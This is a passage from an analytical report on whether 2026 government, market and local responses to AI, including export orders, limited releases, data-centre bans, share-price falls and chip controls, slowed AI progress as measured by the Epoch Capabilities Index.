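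A lower share price affects AI development by making it more expensive to raise money. After a 20% fall, a company has to sell 25% more shares to raise the same amount. So far, AI companies have continued to raise and spend money. Anthropic completed a record-breaking share sale in the same week that the market fell 10%, and Nvidia forecast sales of $130 billion for the next quarter, 12% more than the one before. Nvidia's customers probably committed to many of those purchases before share prices fell, so Heffernan, an investor who recommends AI shares, is too confident in taking this as proof that the fall was noise. If investors' doubts last, lower spending would show up in orders for 2027 and 2028.

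### Rivalry and acceleration

CBS News reports that the White House kept supporting advanced AI despite the warnings because it believes the United States must stay ahead of China. Because models like Mythos made hacking easier, the June order steers federal grants towards companies that use AI to find software flaws. These grants are meant for cyber defence, but they also fund improvements in AI.

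The US military has tried to influence what AI companies build and for whom. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The label bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and the company is suing to remove it. Investors have still valued Anthropic at $965 billion. But other developers now know they can lose a large group of customers by refusing the military, and some may agree to uses they would otherwise have rejected.

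American limits on chip exports have had the largest measured effect of any case here, though the US imposed them more out of fear of what China might do with AI than in response to any disruption. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. The centre has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips are slower and less efficient than Nvidia's.

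The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities in July 2026. An American model had passed that level in early March, so China was a little over four months behind. Comparing single data centres exaggerates the difference in computing power if China has more medium-sized ones. Chinese companies also learn from published research. A shortage of chips may matter more once AI does most AI research.

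The controls have also encouraged China to make its own equipment. Yangtze Memory, the country's largest maker of flash memory, bought about half the equipment for its third factory from Chinese suppliers and plans to buy up to 70% for its fourth. The controls have slowed Chinese AI for now, but they could leave the United States with less influence over it later.

### Whether progress has slowed

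The cases differ greatly in how far they have got.

| AI effect or fear | Response | Input affected | Measured size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability of Mythos and Fable 5 | Export order on Anthropic | Permission and staff | 18 days |
| Hacking ability of new models | Limited release of GPT-5.6 | Permission | About two weeks |
| Hacking ability of new models | Voluntary government review | Permission | Up to 30 days per model |
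| Break-ins at real organisations | White House accord | Conditions on permission | First deadline 31 December 2026 |
| Fear of losing control | Resignations and proposed limits | Staff and permission | Few departures, no agreed limit |
| Bills, water use and pollution | Local bans on data centres | Power and sites | 2.3 gigawatts delayed |
| Public concern about AI | Three proposals in Congress | Permission | No law yet |
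| Doubts about returns, some fear of regulation | Fall in AI shares | Money | Nasdaq down 18% at its November low, no clear fall in spending |
| Fear of Chinese AI | Chip export controls | Chips | Leading Chinese site at 7% of Colossus 2 |

If these responses had slowed AI substantially, the best models should have improved more slowly. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. Its best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. The best score among models without that ability rose by 6 points a year.

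Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, close to the trend. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on 9 November, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it the following week. That was a gain of 11.5 points in five months, compared with about 6 on trend. The best public models therefore improved at almost twice the usual rate while governments, voters and staff were doing the most to restrain AI companies.

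This is strong evidence against a large slowdown so far, but the index can't detect a small one. At 14 points a year, 18 days of progress equals 0.7 points. Epoch AI's 90% range for Fable 5 runs from about 159 to 166, so even a delay of two or three months could fall within the uncertainty about a single model's score. Other measures would help to check the result. Epoch AI uses four to test whether progress has accelerated, including METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score.

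Nobody can observe what would have happened without the responses, either. Fable 5.2 might have arrived in October if Anthropic's foreign staff had not lost access to its best models in June. If so, the loss of access delayed progress by a month, even though the score still ended up well above the trend. Slowing and accelerating effects could also have cancelled out. The index mainly covers models that people outside the companies can test, so a government that delays a release temporarily lowers the best public score without necessarily slowing the research behind the model.

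Some effects would take years to appear. Suppose a data centre takes two years to build after a town approves it, and a company then needs six months to train and release a model there. A refusal in November 2026 would first affect models released in May 2029. The scores from November 2026 reflect decisions about land, power and chips that companies made long before the elections. By contrast, the Commerce Department's letter took effect almost at once, because it applied to models that already existed.

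For the same reason, a vote or a bill doesn't change the path by itself. A local ban changes it only if the developer can't find another site in time. A bill changes it only if Congress passes it, a regulator enforces it and companies can't move the work abroad. As an illustration, if each of these three conditions had an even chance of being met, the bill would have a one-in-eight chance of changing the path. Even a historic proposal in Congress could therefore be unlikely to affect the arrival of superintelligence.

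The index also doesn't measure who controls AI or how safely companies build it. By the end of 2026, American officials were seeing some models before Britain's testers did, and outside assessors were working inside two leading companies, but neither change affected Fable 5.2's score of 174.

Permits, chip orders and companies' spending plans should show a slowdown a year or more before benchmark scores do. If Texas imposes its moratorium and developers replace the lost capacity elsewhere within a few months, local opposition will mostly have relocated AI development, not slowed it. But if total planned capacity for 2028 falls and stays down, the 2026 votes will have begun to slow development.
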